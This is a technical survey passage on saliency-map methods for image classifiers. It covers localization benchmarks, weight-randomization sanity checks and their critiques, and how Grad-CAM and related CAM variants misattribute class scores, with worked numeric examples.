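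### Localization in 2026

According to Murtaza and colleagues, methods from 2016 to 2023 gained about 6 points over CAM on ImageNet. Larger gains have since come from networks with much broader training. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images without labels. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and adds a small module that divides the image patches among three maps: object, background and ambiguous. Training requires that a classifier can recognize the class from the object map but not from the background map.

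Their results, with CAM on VGG-16 for comparison, are as follows. "Class given" means that only the box has to be right.

| Percentage of hits | CAM | GenPromp (2023) | TriLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | 42.8 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, class given | 59.0 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
| Birds, class given | 55.1 | 98.0 | 98.5 |

GenPromp relies on the image generator Stable Diffusion and has over a billion parameters, while TriLite trains fewer than 800,000. The gain over CAM is too large to be explained by the choice of threshold, since Choe and colleagues measured 61.1% for CAM on a VGG network at its best threshold. Much of the gain comes from the pretrained network, though. TriLite scored 71.7% on ImageNet with the class given when it used a transformer trained on ImageNet labels instead of DINOv2.

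Sabaghi and Oramas say that partial coverage still largely persists across the field. Their own method has a new version of the problem. Its maps are so precise that a branch in front of a bird splits the bird into two regions, and the rule of keeping only the largest region then cuts off part of the bird. Drawing one box around all the regions instead raised the score on birds by 0.7 points.

The duck problem also remains. If water alone is enough to recognize boats, TriLite's second training condition pushes water out of the background map, because a classifier could otherwise recognize boats from that map.

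Choe and colleagues' protocol has become the usual one. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses their code and the three IoU thresholds to evaluate maps on bird images, including class activation maps from a VGG-16. It also flags results whose trend differs between thresholds. The debate over protocols continues in medical imaging, where *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) considers baselines that depend only on position.

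### Box scores and faithfulness

A high localization score does not establish that a map is faithful. The test compares the map with the box a person drew around the object, and that box contains no information about what the network used. A blob at the centre of the image explains nothing about the network's decision, yet it scores a hit on more than half of the ImageNet images.

A faithful map can also score badly, like one that covers the water for the boat classifier. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* describes a similar case as a failure, which it calls a false focus. The map for a sink highlights the tap, because taps and sinks usually appear together. But if the network did recognize the sink by its tap, the map was faithful.

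Localization gives some evidence about the network. On an image with a cat and a dog, a map that moves to the right animal whenever the class changes must depend on something specific to that class. But a correct box doesn't show whether the animal or the sofa under it produced most of the class score.

Optimizing for boxes can make an explanation worse. A box should cover the whole object, but if an animal's head contributed most of the score, spreading the map over the body makes it less accurate. Using absolute gradients in Grad-CAM also improved the boxes but made the explanation worse.

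TriLite's classifier uses the transformer's class token, while a separate branch produces the object map. The map can therefore outline a bird perfectly without showing anything about why the classifier chose the species.

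## Testing whether the map depends on the learned weights

A map that only traces the strong edges in a photograph is not evidence of what the network learned. To detect such maps, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter randomization test in 2018. It compares the maps before and after random numbers replace the learned weights. They also proposed a test that uses shuffled labels. Researchers usually call both tests sanity checks.

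### The two procedures

The cascading version of the parameter randomization test works from the top of the network down:

1. Compute the map for one image and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, the one that produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image and class.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well and compute the map again. Continue until no learned weights remain.
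4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first one.

The single-layer version of the test randomizes the weights of one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

After step 2, the network's score for "boat" is a random mixture of features that the lower layers still detect, so it is no longer related to boats. A faithful map would show where this random score comes from, so it should usually differ from the original map, though not necessarily everywhere.

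The 2018 experiments used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%. Its blocks contain filters of several sizes side by side, so each step randomized a whole block. The full cascade took 17 steps. The experiments also covered small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2% accuracy on the digits, while the other had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7%. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

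The label randomization test compares the maps of two networks with the same architecture and training procedure, one trained on the correct labels and the other on randomly shuffled labels. The second network can only memorize its training images. In the 2018 experiments, it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Since it hasn't learned how an object's appearance relates to its name, its maps should differ from those of the first network. The test requires training a network from scratch, and the experiments included it only for the two small datasets.

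### Three ways to compare two maps

Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The result can depend on whether we use signed or absolute values. In the cat and dog example, the class activation map for "cat" has the values 12, 0, −2 and −2. If we replace the weights for "cat", (3, −1), with the random numbers (−2, 1), the values become −8, 0, 2 and 2. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with signed values but +1 with absolute values, which ignore the change of sign.

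The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps $A$ and $B$ in small windows and averages the results. For one window it is

the product $b\cdot s$ of two factors, one for brightness and one for pattern:

$$b = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}, \qquad s = \frac{c_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is the mean value in the window, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances, $v_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The 2018 experiments used windows 5 pixels wide.

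Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) record the directions of the edges in each cell of an image. The cells here are 16 × 16 pixels, and the similarity of two maps is the correlation between their histograms.

To find out what a score of zero means, the same experiments compared plain gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All the measures were within 0.002 of zero. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image, two other pixel-level methods, also scored close to zero against noise. This calibration covers only grainy maps, so it doesn't establish how similar two unrelated smooth heatmaps would be.

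### Which methods pass

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass this test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. A later revision of their paper corrected a bug in the guided backpropagation experiments but did not change the conclusions. In one of their examples, a network estimates a child's age from X-ray images of bones, and guided backpropagation produces practically indistinguishable images whether the network is trained or has completely random weights.

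Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity in a VGG-16. The guided image stayed the same when they randomized only the network's last layer. This is a serious defect for an explanation, because the network distinguishes between classes in that layer.

Resolution alone does not determine whether a map passes the tests. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both give one value per pixel, but only the plain gradient passes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) developed CAMERAS, a technique that combines maps computed at several image scales. They acknowledge that raising a map's resolution can make it fail the tests, but report that their own high-resolution maps pass.

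Integrated gradients gives a less clear result. The method averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline, such as a black image, and the photograph. It then usually multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed the maps with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps from an Inception network looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM with the original was roughly half as high as with it. The multiplication had added the photograph's own structure to the map, and that structure does not depend on the weights.

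Rank correlation fell to nearly zero after the first randomized layer for both versions, so it did not reveal that one of them still visibly showed the photograph. In a text classifier, both versions changed, probably because adding up the values for each word cancels most of the effect of the multiplication.

### Why negative signals make the difference

Grad-CAM depends on the upper layers through its channel weights, which keep their signs until the last step. In the cat and dog network, the weights (3, −1) put the highlight for "cat" at the top left, on the ears. With the random weights (−2, 1), the sum of the weighted feature maps and the final map are

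$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the highlight moves to the bottom row. Other random weights have other effects. If each of the two weights is equally likely to be positive or negative, there are four equally likely outcomes: only the ears light up, only the collar, both, or neither. In a quarter of cases, the highlight is therefore exactly where it was, and a single random draw proves little.

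The same reasoning works for any number of channels if one linear layer follows the feature maps. Suppose its random weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. Before the ReLU, the correlation between the map's values at positions $p$ and $q$ over many draws is then

$$\frac{\sum_k A^k_p A^k_q}{\sqrt{\sum_k (A^k_p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (A^k_q)^2}}$$

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so this correlation is never negative either. Positions that activate the same channels, such as the parts of one animal's body, tend to be bright or dark together. A position where all the feature maps are zero, like the top right corner in the example, stays dark whatever the weights are. So a randomized Grad-CAM map should change in large patches, but only within the regions that the lower layers respond to.

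Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU and, as Nie and colleagues argued, partly reconstructs the input image. Randomizing the weights in higher layers changes how much each filter contributes to the reconstruction, but with hundreds of filters the picture looks much the same. Sixt and colleagues rely on that analysis for guided backpropagation and give their own proof for a different family of methods, which pass back only positive contributions.

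A small calculation shows how the class can have less and less effect on the map such a method produces. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Two classes that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) after two, and (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504) after three. The difference shrinks to a fifth with each layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under fairly mild conditions. In their example from a VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph are almost identical.

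Excitation Backprop belongs to this family. c-MWP builds on it by subtracting a second map for "not this class", which may recover the small difference that is left.

The best evidence that negative signals matter comes from DeepLIFT, which compares an image with a reference image and passes back positive and negative contributions separately, though the two can influence each other in each layer. DeepLIFT was the only method with modified rules that passed Sixt and colleagues' tests. When they removed this interaction, it converged like the others.

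| Method | Kind of map | Result on images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel-level | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse | Passes, but with a high SSIM |
| Guided backpropagation | Pixel-level | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixel-level | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the image | Pixel-level | SSIM stays high |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | Pixel-level | Passes (Kokhlikyan and colleagues) |
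| Deconvolution, Excitation Backprop | Pixel-level | Fails (Sixt and colleagues) |
| DeepLIFT | Pixel-level | Passes (Sixt and colleagues) |

### Why Guided Grad-CAM fails although Grad-CAM passes

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map, which does depend on the weights, by the guided image. In the cat and dog example, this dependence should be enough to change the product. The random weights (−2, 1) turn the coarse map for "cat" into the original map for "dog". If the guided image stays the same, the brightest pixel of the product moves from the top left to the bottom row.

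The following explanation for the failure is an inference from how the method and the similarity measures work. First, the coarse map of a large network probably moves less than the one in the example. Positions on the main object share many active channels, so the whole object often lights up again, and the product then shows the same edges as before.

Second, the similarity measures change little when the coarse factor changes. An enlarged Grad-CAM map varies over tens of pixels, so it is nearly constant within a 5-pixel window. If that constant falls from 1 to 0.5, the product in the window is a half-strength copy of the original. Ignoring the small constants in SSIM, both of its factors are then $2\cdot 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$, so SSIM is 0.64, far above the zero expected for noise. HOG changes even less because it normalizes for contrast. The detail disappears only where the coarse map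 drops to zero, and the two products are identical in windows where the guided image was already empty.

This would make Guided Grad-CAM similar to integrated gradients, where a detailed factor that hardly depends on the weights also dominates the product. A 2018 experiment also suggests this. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same pictures for a photograph with everything except its edges blacked out as for the full photograph. One could test the explanation directly by randomizing the weights for one factor at a time.

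### Why Grad-CAM scores badly on SSIM

On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed high after randomization, so it fails the test by that measure. The high score is probably due to how SSIM works, and a rough calculation, also an inference, shows how it could arise.

Suppose a smooth heatmap highlights 20% of the image, and after randomization it highlights a completely separate 20%. In 60% of the windows both maps are zero, and the formula gives exactly 1. In the other 40% one map is bright and the other is dark, so the result is close to 0. The average is therefore about 0.6, although the highlight has moved completely. If the highlighted areas are uniform, the rank correlation between the two maps is −0.25, which indicates no similarity.

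*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) reports a related case in Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them. Randomizing the network's weights turned its guided backpropagation maps into checkerboards. The pattern shifted across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the checkerboards resembled each other.

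### Noise gets the best score

SSIM errs in the opposite direction for grainy maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows this from the formula. If two maps are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and the pattern factor becomes $c_2/(c_2 + v_A + v_B)$, which is tiny when the maps vary a lot. A program that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score on the randomization test.

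Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its noise. Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by occlusion. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest scores in each map, one after another, and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly did better on this test than the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, and integrated gradients.

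The two tests measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Blurring destroys edges and texture, which matter to most image classifiers whatever the class. Blurring the regions a map marks can therefore lower a trained network's score even if the map does not show why the network chose one breed of dog over another.

### A randomized network keeps some of its old behaviour

Binder and colleagues also question whether a good map should change as much as it must to pass the test. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can either, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. The top right corner of the cat and dog example shows the same effect on a small scale.

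Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are random. Suppose two groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and activations in the stronger group are at least $K$ times as large as those in the weaker group. Binder and colleagues calculate the probability that the stronger group's contribution is positive but smaller than the weaker group's. For $K = 10$, their formula gives about 3% if the groups have equal numbers of units and about 6% if the weaker group has four times as many. Regions that activate the lower layers strongly will therefore usually dominate the new map too.

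Randomizing a layer in a ResNet may barely change the network's outputs, because skip connections carry the layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, many of the 1,000 class scores stayed close to their old values. A map that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented such a network.

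They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. This criticism does not make guided backpropagation a valid explanation of a class, though. No skip connection bypasses the last layer of a VGG-16, so randomizing that layer changes how the network computes its "boat" score. The map should therefore change too, although some similarity to the original would be acceptable.

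Binder and colleagues also attribute some false failures to the use of absolute values. They cite Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the maps keep their signs. The reversal in the cat and dog example is an extreme case of the same effect, since the rank correlation is −1 with signed values and +1 with absolute values.

### Does the result depend on the images?

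Most images in MNIST and ImageNet show one object near the centre. Even an untrained convolutional network responds to the strokes of a digit on an empty background, and a correct map for a trained network should also highlight those strokes. The maps for the two networks can therefore be similar even when the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

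They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what is visible. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In a second task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and never from a second group, which included baboon. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

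In the examples shown, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass the test. Their maps cover only the espresso when the network was trained on pairs, but cover both pictures when the network is untrained or is an ordinary ImageNet network that had not learned the new task. Guided backpropagation therefore does not simply redraw the whole input.

This is a good objection to the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, but it does not refute the narrower finding. Yona and Greenfeld compare whole networks, which may differ in every layer, rather than randomizing only the last layer. A network trained to ignore baboons may have stopped responding to them well below that layer, and guided backpropagation could show this even if it cannot separate two classes that share the same features. They also judge the maps by eye and do not test Grad-CAM.

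Results also vary with the architecture. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each on three object detectors, using 15 images. On EfficientDet-D0, all four methods were sensitive to randomizing the weights. This detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation, which only changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, is identical to the plain gradient. Findings about guided backpropagation on VGG or Inception therefore do not apply to networks without ReLUs, even if the software still uses that name for the method.

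### Repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified tests. The first reduces noise in the maps by averaging them over 50 copies of the image, each with slight random noise added, and then compares the averages. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, so that no learned features survive below the random layers. With averaging, the similarity scores of gradient methods got much worse, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between any two methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

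The second test does without a similarity measure. It sorts the values of a map $e$ into bins, computes the entropy

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$, and reports how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\hat e$ is the map from the random network. The idea is that a network with random weights has less definite outputs, so a faithful map of it should look less orderly.

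In the cat and dog example, the Grad-CAM map has the values 3, 0, 0 and 0, with an entropy of 0.56. With the random weights (−2, 1), the values are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69, which gives a score of 0.23. But the entropy depends only on which values occur, not where. If the random map had been 0, 3, 0 and 0, the score would have been zero even though the highlight had moved to a different corner.

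In some of Hedström and colleagues' experiments, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a "method" that produces random maps. This may be because a random network can easily give Grad-CAM another smooth blob of about the same size in a different place, and this test would not detect the change in position. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result.

Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of each test from 0 to 1. A test scores well if its results change little under small disturbances of the image or the weights and change a lot under large ones. They conclude that the modified tests are generally more reliable than the original, but the gains are small for the methods discussed here. The following ImageNet scores are for a group made up of the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and one other method.

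| Network | Original test | Averaged over noisy copies | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The standard deviations are around 0.05, so these figures do not separate the tests.

Hedström and colleagues also say that every method they tried changes somewhat under randomization, so each passes the yes-or-no version of the test. This finding and Sixt and colleagues' can both hold because the experiments differ. A guided image can stay the same when only the last layer is random and still change once the first layers, whose filters it is made of, are random too.

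### Later readings of the failure

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results of randomization tests. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that methods like guided backpropagation often produce nearly identical pictures after the network's weights are randomized. It argues that people misread these pictures as scores of each pixel's importance, when they represent the input information the network used. It adds that such methods have helped detect spurious correlations, which would be hard to explain if they only traced edges.

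That reading fits the espresso and baboon experiment, where the guided image left out what the network had learned to ignore. It does not make the image more useful for explaining why the network favors one class over another, because the network can use the same information for both classes and weight it differently for each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the sanity checks because of a modified backward rule. It treats this and other failures as cases of people using a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

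### Why passing is not enough

A map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. The counterfactual version of Grad-CAM, for example, reverses the sign of every channel weight. For "cat", it highlights the collar with the learned weights and the ears with the random weights (−2, 1). It responds to randomization as strongly as ordinary Grad-CAM, but anyone who read it as a map of the evidence for "cat" would pick the wrong region.

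A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the 2018 tests, called them useful initial checks but not the ultimate measure of quality. Yona and Greenfeld go further and suspect that the condition is too weak, when tested carefully, to distinguish the existing methods.

The map needs to change only if randomization has changed the function it is meant to explain. One should therefore compare the class scores with and without randomization before concluding that the map is at fault. If the scores still agree, as in the ResNet-34 with one random layer, the map need not change. For Grad-CAM, it also makes sense to repeat the test with several random draws, since the highlight can land in the same place by chance, and to compare signed values from before the final ReLU.

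A high SSIM between smooth maps means little without a baseline. Aुseful baseline would be the SSIM between the trained network's Grad-CAM maps of two unrelated photographs. Grad-CAM passes the test if an image's maps before and after the weights are randomized are no more similar than that. The test does not show whether the highlighted region contributed to the score. Testing that requires changing the image while keeping the network fixed.

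## Checking that the highlighted region contributed to the score

Grad-CAM can highlight a region that had no effect on the class score and miss one that raised it. Both errors can arise because the method averages each channel's gradient over all positions. They affect networks whose last layers treat positions differently, such as VGG with its fully connected layers.

### How averaging goes wrong

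Suppose the last convolutional layer has one channel on a 2 × 2 grid, and a single linear layer computes the score with a separate weight for each position. The activations $A$ and the weights $W$ are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 4 · 1 + 6 · 0 = 4, and all of it comes from the top left. The gradients equal the weights, so their average is 0.25 and the Grad-CAM map is

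$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map is strongest at the bottom right, where the weight is zero. Deleting that activation would leave the score at 4.

Now change one activation and one weight:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left of the image adds 4 to the score and the rest subtracts 2, so the score is 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights over all positions, and here they average to zero, so the map is empty and doesn't show the top left's contribution.

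An empty map can have other causes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports all-zero Grad-CAM maps, mostly for images of a class labelled "None". One of the tested networks, DenseNet121, normally ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so averaging the gradients loses no information. For such a network, a more likely cause is that no position had a positive total, so the final ReLU set the whole map to zero.

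### HiResCAM

The remedy that Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose is to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

For the two examples, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

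The values in the first map add up to 4 and those in the second add up to 2, matching the two scores. In the second map, the bottom right correctly counts against the class, but the ReLU usually applied before display removes this negative value and leaves only the 4.

How much the method guarantees depends on what follows the feature maps:

- **Global average pooling and one linear layer.** At the last layer, HiResCAM reduces to CAM, just as Grad-CAM does. Draelos and Carin name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples.
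- **One fully connected layer without pooling.** The HiResCAM map adds up to the score minus the bias, and each value is the exact contribution of its position. Grad-CAM can fail as in the examples.
- **Several fully connected layers, as in VGG.** Neither method comes with a guarantee.

In the third case, HiResCAM values still add up to the score minus a constant if the later layers contain only linear steps, ReLUs and max pooling. But the constant differs from image to image and can include a contribution that the map doesn't show. Suppose the score is $5 - \max(5 - a,\, 0)$, where $a$ is the mean of one channel. At $a = 8$ the score is 5 and the gradient is zero, because the hidden unit is off. Both maps are therefore blank, even though removing the channel would lower the score to 0.

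Draelos and Carin compared the methods on Pascal VOC 2012, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. They measured how far each map was from the locations the network used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class because its map defines the correct locations for these networks. Grad-CAM's distances on the ResNet variant ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so the two maps often differ considerably.

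Draelos and Carin showed paid workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, with five workers judging each pair. For most classes, the workers more often found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%. Grad-CAM maps also matched the object outlines slightly better, with a mean IoU of 31.8 against 29.1 on the ResNet variant, so the averaging that misrepresents the score can improve the outline.

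The difference can matter to a doctor. In two examples from chest CT scans, HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs to predict a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

### Highlighting what the network cannot see

A network that cannot use part of the image provides a strict test, because any highlight in that part is wrong. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) studied this case in theory and in an experiment in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*.

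Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set to zero all the linear weights that belong to the lower half of the feature maps and draw the other weights and the filters at random, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_c(i,j)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_{ij}\rVert$$

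Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling and $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling. The last factor is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the image patch at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half of the image that cannot affect the score.

This happens because each channel has one weight for the whole grid, so a patch in the unseen half gets the same expected value as an identical patch in the visible half. However, the theorem covers only untrained networks, and it describes their average. Before the ReLU, the value at any position is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of all random networks leave that position dark. The average is positive only because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

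Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a VGG-16 without its last pooling layer, which leaves a 14 × 14 grid. Throughout training, they fixed the weights from the bottom nine rows of this grid to the first fully connected layer at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not influence the output. The network still reached 66.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

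They then made two sets of 100 test images, one by joining pairs of ImageNet photographs and the other with an image generator. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For each map, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the values in the strip by the norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0% and a uniform map 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images, while HiResCAM scored exactly 0%.

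The mean and spread of the norm ratio across images imply that the strip held about 7% of the sum of squares in the Grad-CAM maps. The ratio itself does not measure the strip's share of the highlighted area. The test is also deliberately hard, because a second animal strongly activates the feature maps in the region the network ignores. In an ordinary VGG, the weights differ between positions but aren't zero across whole rows, so the error is probably smaller. This particular error cannot occur at the last layer of a network with global average pooling.

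### The pixels behind a cell

HiResCAM also has a flaw in this experiment, because its enlarged map omits rows that can influence the network. The map is zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% is hidden from the network.

A late activation depends on far more pixels than its grid cell covers. In the restricted VGG, the top five rows of the grid correspond to the top 80 rows of pixels, but their activations depend on the top 170. Units in the fifth row therefore depend on pixels up to 90 rows below their cells. With the same reach on each side, a unit whose cell is 16 pixels wide can depend on an area 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide.

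That is the maximum width, and the area that matters is probably smaller. But even the 72 pixels that Zhou and colleagues measured in a different network would span more than four cells of a 14 × 14 map. A cell over the bow of a boat may therefore be bright because of a wave two cells away.

Changing the channel weights cannot correct this, because all coarse maps assign each activation to its own cell. HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to positions in the feature maps. To learn which pixels mattered, one has to propagate a signal back to the image or change the image.

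### Other ways to weight the channels

Many methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum and change only how they calculate the weights. The table lists the main ones by the fault they address. The last column gives the norm ratio that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured for the unseen strip on the joined photographs.

| Method | Fault it addresses | Cost per map | Unseen strip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | – | One backward pass | 22.7 |
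| Grad-CAM++ | Several objects of the same class | One backward pass | 28.8 |
| XGrad-CAM | The map's total does not match the score | One backward pass | 23.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | Zero or misleading gradients | One run per channel | 21.0 |
| Score-CAM | Zero or misleading gradients | One run per channel | 19.9 |
| LayerCAM | One weight for a whole channel | One backward pass | Not tested |
| HiResCAM | One weight for a whole channel | One backward pass | 0.0 |

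**XGrad-CAM** averages the gradients with the activations as weights, so a position where the channel is inactive no longer counts. Up to a constant factor, its channel weight is

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}\;\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In the first example this is (4 · 1 + 6 · 0)/10 = 0.4, so the map has 1.6 at the top left and 2.4 at the bottom right. These values add up to the score of 4, but most of the total is still at the bottom right, where the weight is zero. In the second example, the map has 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to 2, but the bottom right appears as evidence for the class it counted against. These XGrad-CAM maps illustrate the warning in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) that axioms such as "completeness", meaning a correct total, may not be enough for a useful explanation.

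**Grad-CAM++** uses only positive gradients and adjusts them with second and third derivatives. In a ReLU network, these derivatives of the score itself are zero almost everywhere, so the formula needs another target. With $\exp S_c$, the adjustment multiplies the positive gradient $g^k_{ij}$ by

$$\frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}$$

Positive and negative gradients then can't cancel, so the map for the second example is no longer empty. But it highlights the bottom right at half strength, even though that region lowered the score.

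**Ablation-CAM** sets one channel to zero at a time and records the relative fall in the score:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(k)}}{S_c}$$

where $S_c^{(k)}$ is the score without channel $k$. This solves the example with the score $5 - \max(5 - a,\, 0)$ at $a = 8$. The gradient is zero there, but removing the channel lowers the score from 5 to 0, so its weight is 1. If two channels can each do the job alone, Ablation-CAM fails too. Suppose the score is $5 - \max(5 - a - b,\, 0)$ and both means are 5. Removing either channel leaves the score at 5, so both weights are zero, although removing both channels would bring the score down to 0.

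Score-CAM also avoids gradients. It enlarges each feature map, scales it to values between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. A softmax over the resulting scores gives the channel weights, which are always positive, so no channel can count against the class. Zhang and colleagues describe a version without the softmax that allows negative weights.

Running the network once per channel is slow. A VGG with 512 channels in its last convolutional layer needs 512 runs, compared with one backward pass for Grad-CAM. The running times in *CF-CAM* (2025) work out to 9.3 seconds for Score-CAM, 8.8 seconds for Ablation-CAM and 0.7 seconds for the paper's own method.

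None of these four methods fixes the first example, because each multiplies the channel by a single number. With one channel, the map is either a scaled copy of the feature map or blank.

LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, gives each position its own weight, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the activations (*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, 2025). It gives the right highlight in both examples, and its formula implies that it would leave the unseen strip dark. However, if one channel adds 3 at a position and another subtracts 5, HiResCAM gives −2 and LayerCAM gives 3, so LayerCAM highlights a position that lowered the score overall. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) says LayerCAM's advantage is that it can collect fine detail from earlier layers.

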